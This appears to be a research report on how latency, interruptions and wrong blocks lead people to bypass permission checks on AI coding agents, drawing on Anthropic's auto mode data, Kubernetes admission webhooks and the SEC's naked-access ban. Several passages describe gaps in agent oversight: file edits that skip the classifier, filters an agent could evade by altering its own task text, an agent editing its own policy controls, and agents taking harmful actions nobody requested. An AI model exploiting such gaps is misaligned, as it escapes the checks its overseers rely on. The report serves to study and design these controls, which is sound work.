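Anthropic hasn't published a latency figure for auto mode. Its launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, mentions only a "small impact on token consumption, cost, and latency". The documentation adds that each check requires a round trip to the model before the action can run, mainly for shell commands and network operations. As with Agent-Sentry, the p99 latency is probably the time a call to the slower stage takes, because the first stage sends 8.5% of harmless actions there.

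*Shall We Approve?* (2026) gives a median of 3.2 seconds and a p95 of 6.4 seconds for a different model that approves coding agents' actions. At the median, 40 checks would add 128 seconds to the worked budget's 160 seconds of model time. Without a short report of what each command would do, the median was almost the same (3.3 seconds), but the p95 rose to 11.4 seconds. The report saved time mainly on the slowest decisions, though running each command in a sandbox added about half a second when the approver allowed the command. Auto mode's first stage writes only one token, so its median is probably much shorter.

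In August 2026, Anthropic stopped charging for the classifier's tokens on its individual and team plans, and said it planned to do the same for other customers. For users on those two kinds of plan, this removes the cost of those tokens as one reason, unrelated to latency, to choose bypass mode.

### Tests of auto mode by others

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) stress-tested auto mode in April 2026 with tasks that didn't make clear what the user had authorised. According to a summary on besthub.dev, *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, 93 of the 253 actions that changed something were file edits that never reached the classifier. Auto mode therefore missed every unsafe edit among them, and its overall miss rate was high. The tasks were deliberately harder than ordinary work, so the result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%.

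A command can also do more than its name suggests. In one case from *Shall We Approve?*, the user told the agent to run a deployment tool, which also replaced a source file with a comment. Auto mode allowed the command, which was exactly what the user had requested, and a person reading the same prompt would probably have allowed it too.

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use, by having a model grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose the mode, and Anthropic advises them to review high-stakes changes by hand, so manual sessions may have involved riskier work. That would explain at least part of the difference.

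Anthropic and Apollo Research, a safety company, reduced the classifier's miss rate on artificial attacks from 12% to 7%. Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to try to hijack Claude models running in auto mode, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded. Willison (2026), an independent developer who writes about the security of coding agents, responded that he would like more independent confirmation.

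### The compliance budget

Vendors of fast policy engines, such as SafeClaw, claim that people bypass slow checks, but they offer no data. *The Compliance Budget* (2008), by Adam Beautement, Angela Sasse and Mike Wonham, proposes a theory of why people might stop complying, in which latency is only one part. The paper draws on interviews with 17 employees of two large companies about why they followed or ignored security rules.

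"The Compliance Budget: Managing Security Behaviour in Organisations" found that employees weigh the effort a rule demands against its benefit to themselves and the company. Each employee will put up with only so much effort that mainly benefits the company, and this limit is the compliance budget. Every password change or extra form uses some of it. As employees approach the limit, they become more likely to ignore the next rule, even if it is reasonable and takes little effort.

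If the theory applies to permission prompts, the total burden on the user matters more than the time any one prompt takes. A developer who has spent the morning on other security tasks would tolerate fewer prompts in the afternoon. However, we can't tell from 17 interviews how much of the budget a second of waiting uses, or whether an interruption uses more.

The theory also describes a choice, whereas the testers in Anthropic's experiment may have stopped noticing the content of the prompts. The same user can do both, but the remedies differ. Someone who deliberately starts in bypass mode might accept a less burdensome check, while someone who approves prompts by reflex needs prompts that stand out.

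### Separating four reasons for bypassing a check

People may bypass a check for four reasons, and a faster policy engine addresses only the first:

| Reason | What the user experiences | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting time | The agent is idle until the decision arrives | A faster decision |
| Interruption | The user has to stop other work to answer | Fewer prompts |
| Wrong blocks | The check refuses a harmless action | A more accurate check |
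| Prompts nearly always approved | Reading the prompt seems pointless | Asking only when the answer is in doubt |

Waiting time influences decisions, at least among the people who design checks. Anthropic says it lets file edits skip the classifier so that routine coding avoids its latency, and because developers can review edits later through version control. This exemption is itself a bypass, and in tests by Ji and colleagues it covered more than a third of the actions that changed something.

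For users, the most important delay is usually the wait for a person to answer a prompt. In its launch announcement, Anthropic noted that frequent prompts keep people from starting a large task and walking away. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes how work at Gusto, a payroll software company, used to stall until someone approved access to a folder. Suppose a task produces 20 prompts. Answering each in 5 seconds adds 100 seconds in total, but if one appears just as the user leaves for a half-hour meeting, that prompt alone adds 18 times as much.

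Users lose patience with slow agents. When Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions, Claude attributed 17% of them to the agent being slow, hanging or doing too much. This category includes complaints about more than slowness, and it concerns the agent's work rather than the checks on its actions.

**Interruption** has more direct support. Before the user study in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of the 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only three said they read prompts carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 incident reports. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, which the paper attributes to the hundreds of prompts per session they would otherwise have had to answer. Incident reports can't show how common automatic approval is, because people rarely report sessions in which nothing went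 wrong.

If interruption is the main problem, showing fewer prompts should help even if each one takes just as long to answer. A sandbox reduces prompts by letting the agent act freely within fixed limits. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that automatic approval inside a sandbox cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%. That figure doesn't measure how many users stopped bypassing the prompts.

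Anthropic added a slower second stage to auto mode and accepted more missed dangers to reduce wrong blocks. This suggests that it considers wrong blocks a greater threat to adoption than a longer wait on some actions. It hasn't published data on how many users leave auto mode after a wrong block.

Usage figures can also be misleading. At Gusto, about 10% of session transcripts included a denial by auto mode, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the classifier is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks. But at a wrong-block rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 classified actions has about a 10% chance of at least one wrong block. Without knowing how long Gusto's sessions were, we can't tell whether most of the denials were correct.

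Users have little reason to read prompts they nearly always approve. At an approval rate of 97%, a user rejects one prompt in 33. If reading each one takes 10 seconds, the user spends over five minutes reading for every rejection. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, although a plan presumably takes longer to read than a single command. The comparison is loose because a user may reject a plan for its design rather than its safety, but it does show that people will stop and think when their answer affects the result.

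People may ask for prompts that they then approve without much thought. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 113 participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Those who could set rules in advance chose "ask me" for most rules. When the agent went beyond its task, participants approved most of those actions at the prompt.

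### What surveys can and can't tell us

The most detailed survey comes from Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, who interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions:

- 47.7% said they read requests carefully.
- 33.6% said they had become less careful over time.
- 20.6% said they approved requests by default.
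- 22.4% refused to give blanket permission and preferred to be asked each time.

These are volunteers describing their own behaviour, and Salerno and colleagues expect that the share who have become less careful is an underestimate.

The reasons people gave overlap. One interviewee said prompts defeat the purpose of a fast tool because "every 10 seconds I have to click something", a complaint about both waiting and interruption. Another had three hours to deliver a piece of work and read none of the agent's output. That time pressure came from a deadline, and even an instant prompt would have taken time to read. A third stopped caring after seeing many similar requests.

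In the survey, 42.1% of respondents agreed that they sometimes skip or shorten their review of the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or information overload. This was the survey question closest to latency, but respondents could agree for any one of those reasons, and the question concerned the agent's reasoning, not its permission prompts.

None of these studies isolates the effect of latency. Anthropic's figures on bypass mode don't either, because that mode removes all four burdens at once. Auto mode is closer to a natural experiment because it removes most interruptions but adds a short wait that bypass mode doesn't have. If people avoided even a short wait, many would stay in bypass mode. By August 2026, when auto mode was already in use, 25% of sessions still started in bypass mode. But Anthropic doesn't report how many of those users had tried auto mode, and they could also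 have been avoiding token charges or wrong blocks, or keeping an old setting.

Anthropic has enough users to test directly whether waiting makes people switch to bypass mode. It could randomly assign auto mode users an extra delay of zero, one or three seconds per classified action, leave the classifier's decisions unchanged, and count how many in each group switched. The groups would have the same prompts and the same rate of wrong blocks, so any difference between them would be due to the wait.

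## Kubernetes admission webhooks: what happens when a check times out

Kubernetes is open-source software that runs programs across a group of servers, called a cluster. It can ask an outside policy service to approve each change before accepting it. If the service doesn't answer, every change to a company's servers can be held up, whereas an unanswered permission prompt usually holds up one agent. Kubernetes operators have long had to choose whether to allow a change when a check goes unanswered (failing open) or block it (failing closed), and agent developers now face the same choice.

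### How Kubernetes checks a change

Every change to a cluster goes through a central component, the API server. Suppose a company limits each program to 20 copies, and a developer asks for 50. An operator can enforce the limit with an admission webhook, which makes the API server ask a policy service for a decision:

1. The API server compares the request with the webhook's filters, which can limit the check to certain operations, kinds of object or parts of the cluster.
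2. If the request matches, the API server holds it and sends a description to the policy service.
3. The service evaluates its rules and replies.
4. The API server saves the change or returns an error to the developer.

Mutating webhooks can also edit the request, such as by lowering the number of copies to 20. The API server calls them one after another, so their delays add up. It then calls the validating webhooks, which can only accept or reject the request. It calls these all at once, so the developer waits only for the slowest.

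According to Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control*, the timeout for a webhook call defaults to 10 seconds and can be set from 1 to 30. If the service doesn't reply in time, the failure policy determines whether Kubernetes rejects the request (`Fail`) or lets it continue (`Ignore`). The default is `Fail`, so Kubernetes fails closed unless the operator changes the setting.

Gatekeeper, which runs Open Policy Agent as an admission webhook, does the opposite by default and lets a request through when the check times out. Gatekeeper's *Failing Closed*, from version 3.17 of its documentation, gives the default as `Ignore` and uses a 3-second timeout in its sample configuration. Gatekeeper relies on a later audit to find objects that break the rules. Styra's *Fail Open Mitigation* also recommends failing open for webhooks that cover all resources, and monitoring for violations that get in. Catching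 violations afterward works better for Kubernetes than for many agents, because an operator can cut a program from 50 running copies to 20 but can't recall an email that an agent has sent.

Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* recommends a short timeout, policy services that typically respond within milliseconds, and several copies of each service behind a load balancer. It also recommends that mutating webhooks fail open, with a validating check on the final result. For example, if the service that lowers replica counts is down, a request for 50 replicas continues unedited and the validating check rejects it, while a request for 10 goes through. Checks on an agent's emails could work the same way. If the software that masks personal data failed, an email would continue to a final check, which would block it only if it contained unmasked data.

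### Ten unanswered checks an hour

Suppose a cluster receives 1,000 changes an hour, 1% of which break a rule, and the operator sets the webhook's timeout at the policy service's p99 latency. Over ten hours, 100 checks time out, and one of those changes breaks a rule. Failing open means the API server accepts all 100 changes, including the forbidden one, while failing closed means it rejects them all, including the 99 legitimate ones.

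Overload raises both numbers. In the simple queue model used earlier, the chance of missing a deadline falls exponentially with the share of time the server is idle. If *ρ* is the share of time it is busy, and the operator set the timeout at the p99 when *ρ* was 0.5, then

share of checks unanswered = 0.01^(2(1 − ρ))

Suppose other clusters that use the same service start sending more requests, while this one still sends 1,000 an hour:

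| Time the service is busy | Mean response time, compared with normal | Unanswered checks per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1× | 10 |
| 80% | 2.5× | 158 |
| 90% | 5× | 398 |
| 95% | 10× | 631 |

The API server accepts all unanswered changes if the webhook fails open and rejects them all if it fails closed. At 80% the service still keeps up with its load, but it misses the deadline 16 times as often. A real service with several workers would probably degrade less steeply.

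Failing closed can also add to the overload, because clients often retry a rejected request. If every client retried once after a timeout, the service that was busy 80% of the time would be busy about 93% of the time. About half of all checks would then time out, causing still more retries.

A longer timeout leaves fewer checks unanswered but holds more requests open. If a cluster receives 50 changes a second and the policy service stops responding, a 10-second timeout keeps 500 requests waiting at once, compared with 50 for a one-second timeout. The API server limits how many requests it handles at a time. SysEleven, a hosting company, has seen slow webhook calls congest the API server until unrelated requests timed out, including attempts to fix the problem. Failing open doesn't prevent this, because each request still waits for the full timeout.

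Timeouts at different layers also have to be compatible. If a policy engine denies any request it can't evaluate within 15 seconds, but the webhook fails open after 10, the API server would accept the change before the engine could deny it. SUSE's admission controller avoids this by rejecting any policy time limit longer than the webhook's timeout.

### Two outages caused by failing closed

Venafi, a security company, describes an outage on a development cluster that many teams shared. Engineers from its Jetstack business had added Open Policy Agent as an admission webhook and were upgrading the cluster on Google's managed Kubernetes service:

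1. While a new API server was starting, it tried to update a configuration object.
2. The update matched the webhook, but Open Policy Agent wasn't responding, so the update timed out.
3. The API server couldn't finish starting without the update. It crashed repeatedly and the upgrade stalled.
4. The cluster's API became intermittently unavailable, so the machines running the teams' programs couldn't report that they were healthy. Google's automatic repair destroyed and recreated them in an endless loop, and every team lost service.

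The policy had rules for only two kinds of network object, and the configuration object wasn't one of them, so the check that caused the outage had nothing to enforce.

The engineers deleted the webhook to restore service. They then limited it to the two kinds of object it had rules for, and only in the parts of the cluster that developers use. They also added a health check that restarts Open Policy Agent when it stops responding. They noted that alerts on API response times might have revealed a general slowdown when they first installed the webhook.

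In the other outage, a longer timeout wouldn't have helped. *Kyverno killed my API Server. Again* (zwindler, 2026) describes a staging cluster that used Kyverno, another policy engine, with a webhook that failed closed. After an upgrade in February 2026, the API server had to create a new kind of object that defines the cluster's internal network addresses. It needed Kyverno's approval first, but it couldn't reach Kyverno until the network was running.

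The team normally breaks such deadlocks by deleting the webhook through the API server, but this time the server wouldn't start. They disabled all validating webhooks in its configuration, let the network and Kyverno start, and could then turn the webhooks back on. To prevent a repeat, they excluded two kinds of network object from Kyverno's checks.

Both checks failed closed, and both teams had to switch them off to recover, which let requests through unchecked. The checks had stopped responding altogether, which is different from being a few milliseconds too slow. But zwindler's team had already excluded some other events from checking because, even under ordinary load, the volume of checks was overloading Kyverno or the API server.

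Some cloud providers now try to prevent these outages. Google Cloud warns customers about unavailable or unsafe webhooks, and AWS's *Admission Webhook Protection* exempts essential system objects from customers' webhooks. However, Kubernetes warns that if a filter uses labels to decide which objects to exempt, users may be able to skip the check by changing a label. An agent could do the same if a filter depended on text the agent writes, such as its task description.

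### Moving the rules into the API server

Kubernetes' *KEP-3488* (2022), a design proposal, argues that webhooks force operators to choose between a less available cluster and weaker enforcement. Its remedy is the validating admission policy, a rule that the API server evaluates itself. Kubernetes (2022) released a first test version in December of that year, and Kubernetes (2024) made the feature generally available in version 1.30. The limit on copies takes one line:

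```
object.spec.replicas <= 20
```

The API server can run this check without calling another service over the network, so the check still works if the network fails. According to the proposal, this makes failing closed far safer. The added latency was expected to be negligible, but the proposal left measuring it for later.

The API server also counts the computation each of these rules uses and applies the failure policy if the count exceeds a limit. The count depends only on the rule and its input data, whereas a timeout also depends on how busy the machine is. A request that stays within the limit in testing will therefore stay within it on an overloaded server, provided the data is the same.

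An attacker therefore can't push a normal-sized request over the limit by flooding the server. A very large request could still exceed it, so an important rule should fail closed.

Kubernetes recommends using rules built into the API server wherever they are sufficient. These rules can't query outside systems, so a policy that depends on a separate security scanner still needs a webhook. According to DevOpsCube's *How to Implement Native Admission Policies in Kubernetes*, built-in rules that edit requests became stable in version 1.36. An agent's fixed rules can similarly move into its runtime, but a model judge usually needs separate hardware and would still need a timeout.

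### What vendors recommend for agents

*Implementing AI Guardrails*, a guide by Bhavsar published by the monitoring company Splunk, gives guardrails a budget of 50–200 ms. Bhavsar recommends failing open and alerting the operators if a guardrail exceeds 200 ms, but failing closed if a safety-critical guardrail, such as one that removes personal data, times out. The guide doesn't make clear which rule applies to a safety-critical check that takes 250 ms.

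Checks could time out even when nothing is broken. Bhavsar recommends a sequence of up to five checks, from pattern matching to a small model judge, and their longest listed times add up to 240 ms. It would be safer to treat 200 ms as a target, with an alert when the checks exceed it, and set a longer timeout for deciding whether the action runs.

PolicyLayer's two steps time out after 5 and 2 seconds by default, far longer than they usually take, so a moderately slow check delays the payment without blocking it. PolicyLayer still fails closed in an outage so that agents can't exceed their limits.

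Adjudon's *Performance & SLOs* argues for failing open. Adjudon sells a service that checks and records agents' decisions, with a p99 latency target below 45 ms. The company promises in its terms that an outage will never block a customer's agents. If the service doesn't answer, Adjudon's software records the decision locally and lets the agent continue, although customers can choose to block instead. This protects customers from the vendor's failures but lets actions run unchecked. Adjudon guarantees 99.9% availability on its main paid plans, which permits 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. An agent that acts every four seconds could take about 650 unchecked actions in that time.

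Akka blocks the action if a check is unavailable, arguing that a guardrail that fails open stops enforcing policy under the load that makes enforcement important. In the queue example, failing open would let 398 of 1,000 changes through unchecked when the service is busy 90% of the time. But failing closed would block the same 398 changes, and operators might then switch the check off entirely, as the two Kubernetes teams did.

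### Choosing by the harm an action can do

Let *p* be the share of unanswered actions that are harmful, *H* the cost of letting one of them run and *B* the cost of blocking a legitimate action. Failing closed is cheaper on average when

pH > (1 − p)B

Suppose blocking a legitimate refund costs a shop $5 in staff time, and a fraudulent refund costs the full amount:

| Refund | Share of unanswered requests that are fraudulent | Average cost of failing open | Average cost of failing closed |
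|---|---|---|---|
| $120 | 1% | $1.20 | $4.95 |
| $1,200 | 1% | $12.00 | $4.95 |
| $120 | 10% | $12.00 | $4.50 |

The shop should let small refunds through and block large ones, as long as fraud is rare among the unanswered requests. An attacker who can slow the policy service can raise the share of fraud by sending fraudulent requests during the slowdown, as in the last row. An operator should therefore estimate *p* both for an attack and for an ordinary day.

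The share is also likely to be higher in a layered check such as Agent-Sentry, whose judge averages 1.2 seconds per call. A 200 ms limit would cut off most or all of those calls. If the system then failed open, it would allow the actions its scorer was uncertain about.

In one Kubernetes example, what happens when a check errors or times out depends on the potential harm. One webhook lets ordinary changes through, while a second blocks changes to access rights. In an emergency, administrators with a special permission can skip the second webhook, but it still applies to everyone else. Bhavsar's advice to let a check on tone fail open follows the same principle. AARM, by contrast, requires a system to deny deferred actions on timeout, whatever the potential harm.

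### Firewall features switched off for speed

The Kubernetes teams disabled checks that had stopped responding, whereas a 2014 McAfee survey covered security features that worked but slowed the network. McAfee reported that more than a third of the 504 IT professionals surveyed had turned off firewall features, or declined to enable them, to improve network performance. TechCentral.ie's *Firewall admins turning off security to boost performance* puts the share who had turned features off at 32%. The features included intrusion prevention, spam filtering and antivirus scanning. According to Tech Monitor, almost 60% of respondents hadn't disabled any features.

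McAfee had a commercial interest in this result. It sold a firewall, and in the same press release it claimed that its product slowed down less than competitors' products when security features were on. The respondents were also describing their own behaviour, and McAfee didn't explain in the release how it recruited them.

The survey is still more direct evidence about slowness than Anthropic's figures on permission prompts, because the respondents gave performance as their reason. Interruptions are an unlikely explanation, since firewall features usually run without asking anyone for approval.

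But the slowdown was large. In tests McAfee cited, deep packet inspection, which examines the contents of network traffic, cut throughput by about 40%, enough to make a large transfer take 67% longer. In the worked budget, a model judge on every action added 30% to the agent's model time, and a 50 ms policy check added 1.25%. The survey therefore gives more reason to expect people to switch off a model judge than a policy engine that answers in milliseconds.

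## Pre-trade risk checks in stock markets: a bypass for speed and its prohibition

The evidence from US stock trading includes estimates of how much activity skipped a check, whereas the McAfee survey relied on self-reports. By 2009, firms were sending a large share of their orders to exchanges without any check by a broker, partly to save a few hundred microseconds. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) banned the practice in November 2010.

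### What a broker checks

Only registered brokers can be members of a US stock exchange. Other trading firms send orders under a broker's identifier, and the broker is legally responsible for those orders. Before an order reaches the exchange, the broker can run a pre-trade risk check, which is similar to checking an AI agent's action before it runs.

Suppose a customer has a credit limit of $200,000 and has already used $150,000 of it. The broker's system might handle four possible next orders as follows:

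| Next order | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 300 shares at $20 | Accept | Exposure rises to $156,000 |
| 3,000 shares at $20 | Reject | Exposure would reach $210,000 |
| 2 shares at $2,000, when the market price is $2 | Reject | The price is far from the market's |
| 300 shares at $20, sent 50 times in a second | Reject the repeats | They look like duplicates |

The third row adapts an example from the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access*, the release that adopted the ban. The customer wanted 2,000 shares at $2 but swapped the quantity and the price.

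A faulty trading program can do far more damage than a typing error. In another of the SEC's examples, a program sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, it sends orders worth $720 million.

### Three routes to the exchange

With ordinary direct market access, a customer's orders pass through the broker's trading system. Sponsored access lets the orders bypass that system and reach the exchange directly or through another company's technology. Sponsored access can include a risk check, and traders called it "unfiltered" or "naked" when it didn't.

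Lee, in *Land of Sponsored Access*, gives typical latencies for each route from research by Aite Group, the consultancy he worked for:

| Route | Pre-trade check | Latency |
|---|---|---|
| Direct market access | Yes | 4,000–8,000 microseconds |
| Filtered sponsored access, from computers housed near the exchange's | Yes | 550–750 microseconds |
| Naked access | No | 250–350 microseconds |

Naked access was about 350 microseconds faster than filtered access, using the midpoint of each range. Lee estimates that a typical set of checks took 125 microseconds, at 5–10 microseconds per check, so the checks account for only about a third of the difference. Most of the rest probably came from naked access's shorter network path, so filtered access would still have been slower even if the checks had been instant.

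A few hundred microseconds can determine who gets a trade. Suppose a market maker, a firm that continuously offers to buy and sell, is offering to sell 1,000 shares at $20.00 each when news makes them worth $20.05. The firm needs 500 microseconds to withdraw the offer. A trader whose order arrives in 300 microseconds makes $50, while an order that takes 650 microseconds arrives after the offer has been withdrawn.

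Aite Group estimated that naked access accounted for 38% of US stock trading volume, a figure the SEC cited from a newspaper report. A Reuters story quoted in Crossing Wall Street's *"Naked Access" now 38% of U.S. Trading* (2009) put the share at only 9% in 2005. Lime Brokerage told the SEC that estimates ranged from 10% to 38%, and that the share of orders was probably much higher than the share of trades. Even 10% of the market is a lot of unchecked trading, though Lime had campaigned against naked access and so had an interest in the practice looking widespread.

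Firms had reasons besides speed to skip the check. Lee calls latency "one of the main factors", and also mentions discounts for firms that combine their trading volume. Filtered access often cost more. The SEC adds that sponsored access could help firms keep trading strategies confidential. The 38% figure therefore doesn't show how many firms would have skipped the check for speed alone.

### Why brokers gave up the check

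A broker that insisted on checks risked losing customers to one that didn't. Suppose two brokers compete for customers who pay $10 million a year in fees and always choose the faster service. If both are equally fast, they split the business. Offering naked access costs a broker an average of $3 million a year in losses from unchecked errors. Their annual profits, before other costs, are:

| | B checks orders | B offers naked access |
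|---|---|---|
| A checks orders | A: $5 million, B: $5 million | A: $0, B: $7 million |
| A offers naked access | A: $7 million, B: $0 | A: $2 million, B: $2 million |

Each broker earns more by dropping the check, whatever the other does. But if both drop it, each earns $2 million instead of $5 million. A rule that makes both brokers keep the check leaves them better off, even before counting the harm that errors do to other traders.

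In practice, not all customers switch brokers for a small gain in speed. The SEC noted that some brokers had refused to offer naked access because of the risk, but argued that without a rule, competition could force them to offer it. Wedbush Securities, a broker, similarly commented on the proposal that if every order had to pass certain checks, firms would no longer gain speed by avoiding them.

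### What Rule 15c3-5 requires

All five SEC commissioners voted for the ban, according to WatersTechnology's *SEC Scraps Naked Access*. Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, requires brokers to have automated controls that reject an order before it reaches the exchange if it would exceed a credit or capital limit. The controls must also be designed to catch duplicate orders, implausible prices or sizes, and trades in securities that the customer is not allowed to trade. The rule covers brokers' own trading as well as their customers'.

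The controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". A broker can buy the software from an independent company or an exchange, but it can't use software that its customer built or controls. Some customers had better technology than their brokers, but the SEC didn't want them to police themselves. Customers can still add stricter checks. The broker must review its controls every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

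Most of the 47 comment letters supported the rule's aims, but several objected to the delay:

- The American Bar Association's securities committee said the added latency would make some small firms' trading algorithms ineffective.
- Fortis, a bank that cleared trades, said that requiring software independent of the customer "could destroy the business model" for some brokers and options traders.
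- Jane Street, a trading firm, warned that small brokers would be unable to compete with larger ones that could afford fast direct connections.

The SEC accepted that the rule would probably increase latency, reduce liquidity (how easily people can trade without moving the price) and raise trading costs, and that some small brokers might merge. It judged that preventing unchecked trading justified these effects. It estimated that 1,375 brokers would spend a total of $114 million at first and $113 million a year afterwards, an average of a little over $80,000 per broker in both cases. Some brokers said their costs would be between $500,000 and more than $2 million a year.

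### Making the required checks fast

The rule leaves slow analysis out of the pre-trade check. Brokers must receive reports of completed trades immediately, but they can look for fraud and market manipulation later. The SEC also avoided some duplicate checks. If an exchange must forward an order to another exchange with a better price, the broker that carries it needs to repeat only the error checks, because the order has just passed the full set.

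Credit limits have to stay in the pre-trade check. Goldman Sachs proposed counting only completed trades against the limit, which would have stopped a customer only after it had exceeded the limit. The SEC refused because losses can build up too quickly, giving the example of a faulty program that sends orders worth $6 million every second.

A broker can check a credit limit quickly by keeping a running total in memory. This is harder when a customer trades on several exchanges, because the total has to include all of them. The SEC allows brokers to divide the limit instead. For example, a customer with a $1 million limit and access to five exchanges could have a limit of $200,000 on each. Each check then needs only a local total and doesn't have to wait for messages from the other four exchanges. But the customer can't spend more than $200,000 on one exchange, even if it has spent nothing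 on the others.

An operator could divide a spending limit among AI agents in the same way. PolicyLayer's payment service keeps a central total instead, so its customers can use their whole limit anywhere but have to wait for a network request.

Orders are also well suited to hardware checks. Brokers and their suppliers have put risk checks on field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits engineers can configure for a particular task. Price and quantity have known positions in an order message, so a circuit can compare them with stored limits as the message passes through. The circuit can make several comparisons at once, without waiting for an operating system. Hardware checks can shorten the 125 microseconds Lee gives for the checks, but not the average of 450 microseconds he gives for the network connection.

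The checks need to be accurate as well as fast. Lee warns that when a trading strategy places many orders and cancels most of them, ordinary filters can wrongly block a significant share. The SEC lets brokers count an open order at less than its full value if a tested model shows that it probably won't lead to a trade. If only 5% of a firm's orders led to trades, a broker might count $1 million of open orders as $50,000. Brokers can also tolerate more apparent duplicates from high-speed traders.

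### What happened to trading

The last part of the rule took effect in November 2011. Chakrabarty, Jain and colleagues (2021) found in *Unfiltered market access and liquidity* that the new checks delayed orders and drove some strategies that depended on low latency out of the market. This is stronger evidence than the 38% estimate that speed mattered, because it describes what happened when the checks became compulsory.

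However, liquidity improved and trading costs fell, the opposite of what the SEC had expected. Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute this to market makers having more time to update their prices. In the earlier example, if the fast trader's order takes 650 microseconds instead of 300, the market maker can withdraw its offer in time. Market makers who lose less money to fast traders can offer everyone better prices, and competition led them to pass the whole benefit on to other traders.

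The delay was useful in stock markets because fast traders profited partly at other people's expense. Slowing down an AI agent that is tidying a repository has no comparable benefit.

### Knight Capital: a monitor that couldn't stop orders

Knight Capital, a large US broker, had a risk-monitoring tool when its trading system failed on 1 August 2012. The failure unfolded as follows:

1. Customers sent Knight 212 small orders. Some of them triggered a known defect in its order router, which then couldn't recognise when an order had been filled, according to the UNSW Centre for Law, Markets and Regulation's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule*.
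2. Over 45 minutes, the router sent millions of orders to the market. The SEC found that they led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.
3. Knight's staff looked for the fault while the orders continued. The monitoring tool had no link to order entry, so exceeding the firm's capital limits didn't stop the router, as Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* explains.
4. By the time the orders stopped, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of stocks it didn't want and had sold short about $3.15 billion of others, according to the SEC order quoted by Courthouse News. It lost more than $460 million.

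Knight wasn't using naked access, and nothing in the SEC's findings suggests that it had left out a check to save time. The failure came from where the check was placed. A tool that only reports a problem depends on a person to act, and Knight lost about $10 million a minute on average while the orders continued. Such a tool wouldn't count as an action check under AARM's R1 because it can't block anything.

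In 2013, Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first case the SEC (2013) brought under the rule. The penalty was less than 3% of the trading loss, so the loss gave other brokers a much stronger reason than the penalty did to fix their controls.

The rule has been more successful at ending naked access than at preventing inadequate checks. FINRA, which supervises US brokers, says in *Market Access* that the rule has "effectively" prohibited the practice. Its *Market Access Rule* still lists firms that failed to set reasonable order limits. Bashur and Eckert (2021), in *10 Years On, SEC's Market Access Rule Still Lacks Clarity*, put fines in the rule's first decade at about $80 million and complain that brokers had to learn what the rule required from enforcement cases.

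### How far the comparison with AI agents goes

Agent vendors could face the same competitive pressure as brokers. The trading firm gained the speed, while its broker and the rest of the market bore much of the risk. A company might likewise choose an agent with fewer checks because it finishes sooner, even though a leak would mainly hurt the company's customers. The SEC's reason for requiring independent controls also applies to agents, since an agent that can edit its own policy controls the checks on its own actions.

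The checks themselves are much less alike. A broker can compare an order's price and size with numerical limits, but an agent's email or shell command can contain almost anything. Some agent actions have similar limits, such as a maximum refund. Others may need a model judge. Agent-Sentry's judge took 1.2 seconds, almost 10,000 times as long as a broker's 125 microseconds of checks.

Saving 350 microseconds could win a trade, but most agents spend seconds on each model turn. The popularity of naked access is therefore weak evidence of whether people would bypass a fast policy engine. It is more relevant to agents that compete for something scarce, such as concert tickets, where the first request wins.

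A similar ban for AI agents would also be harder to enforce. Because exchanges admit only registered brokers, the SEC could reach every order on an exchange by regulating a limited number of firms. Some private trading systems did accept orders from firms that weren't brokers, so the SEC made the systems' operators responsible for checking those orders. Agents' actions don't all pass through a comparable intermediary. A bank could require a check on every payment an agent makes through it, but not on a command such as `rm -rf build` that the agent runs on a developer's laptop.
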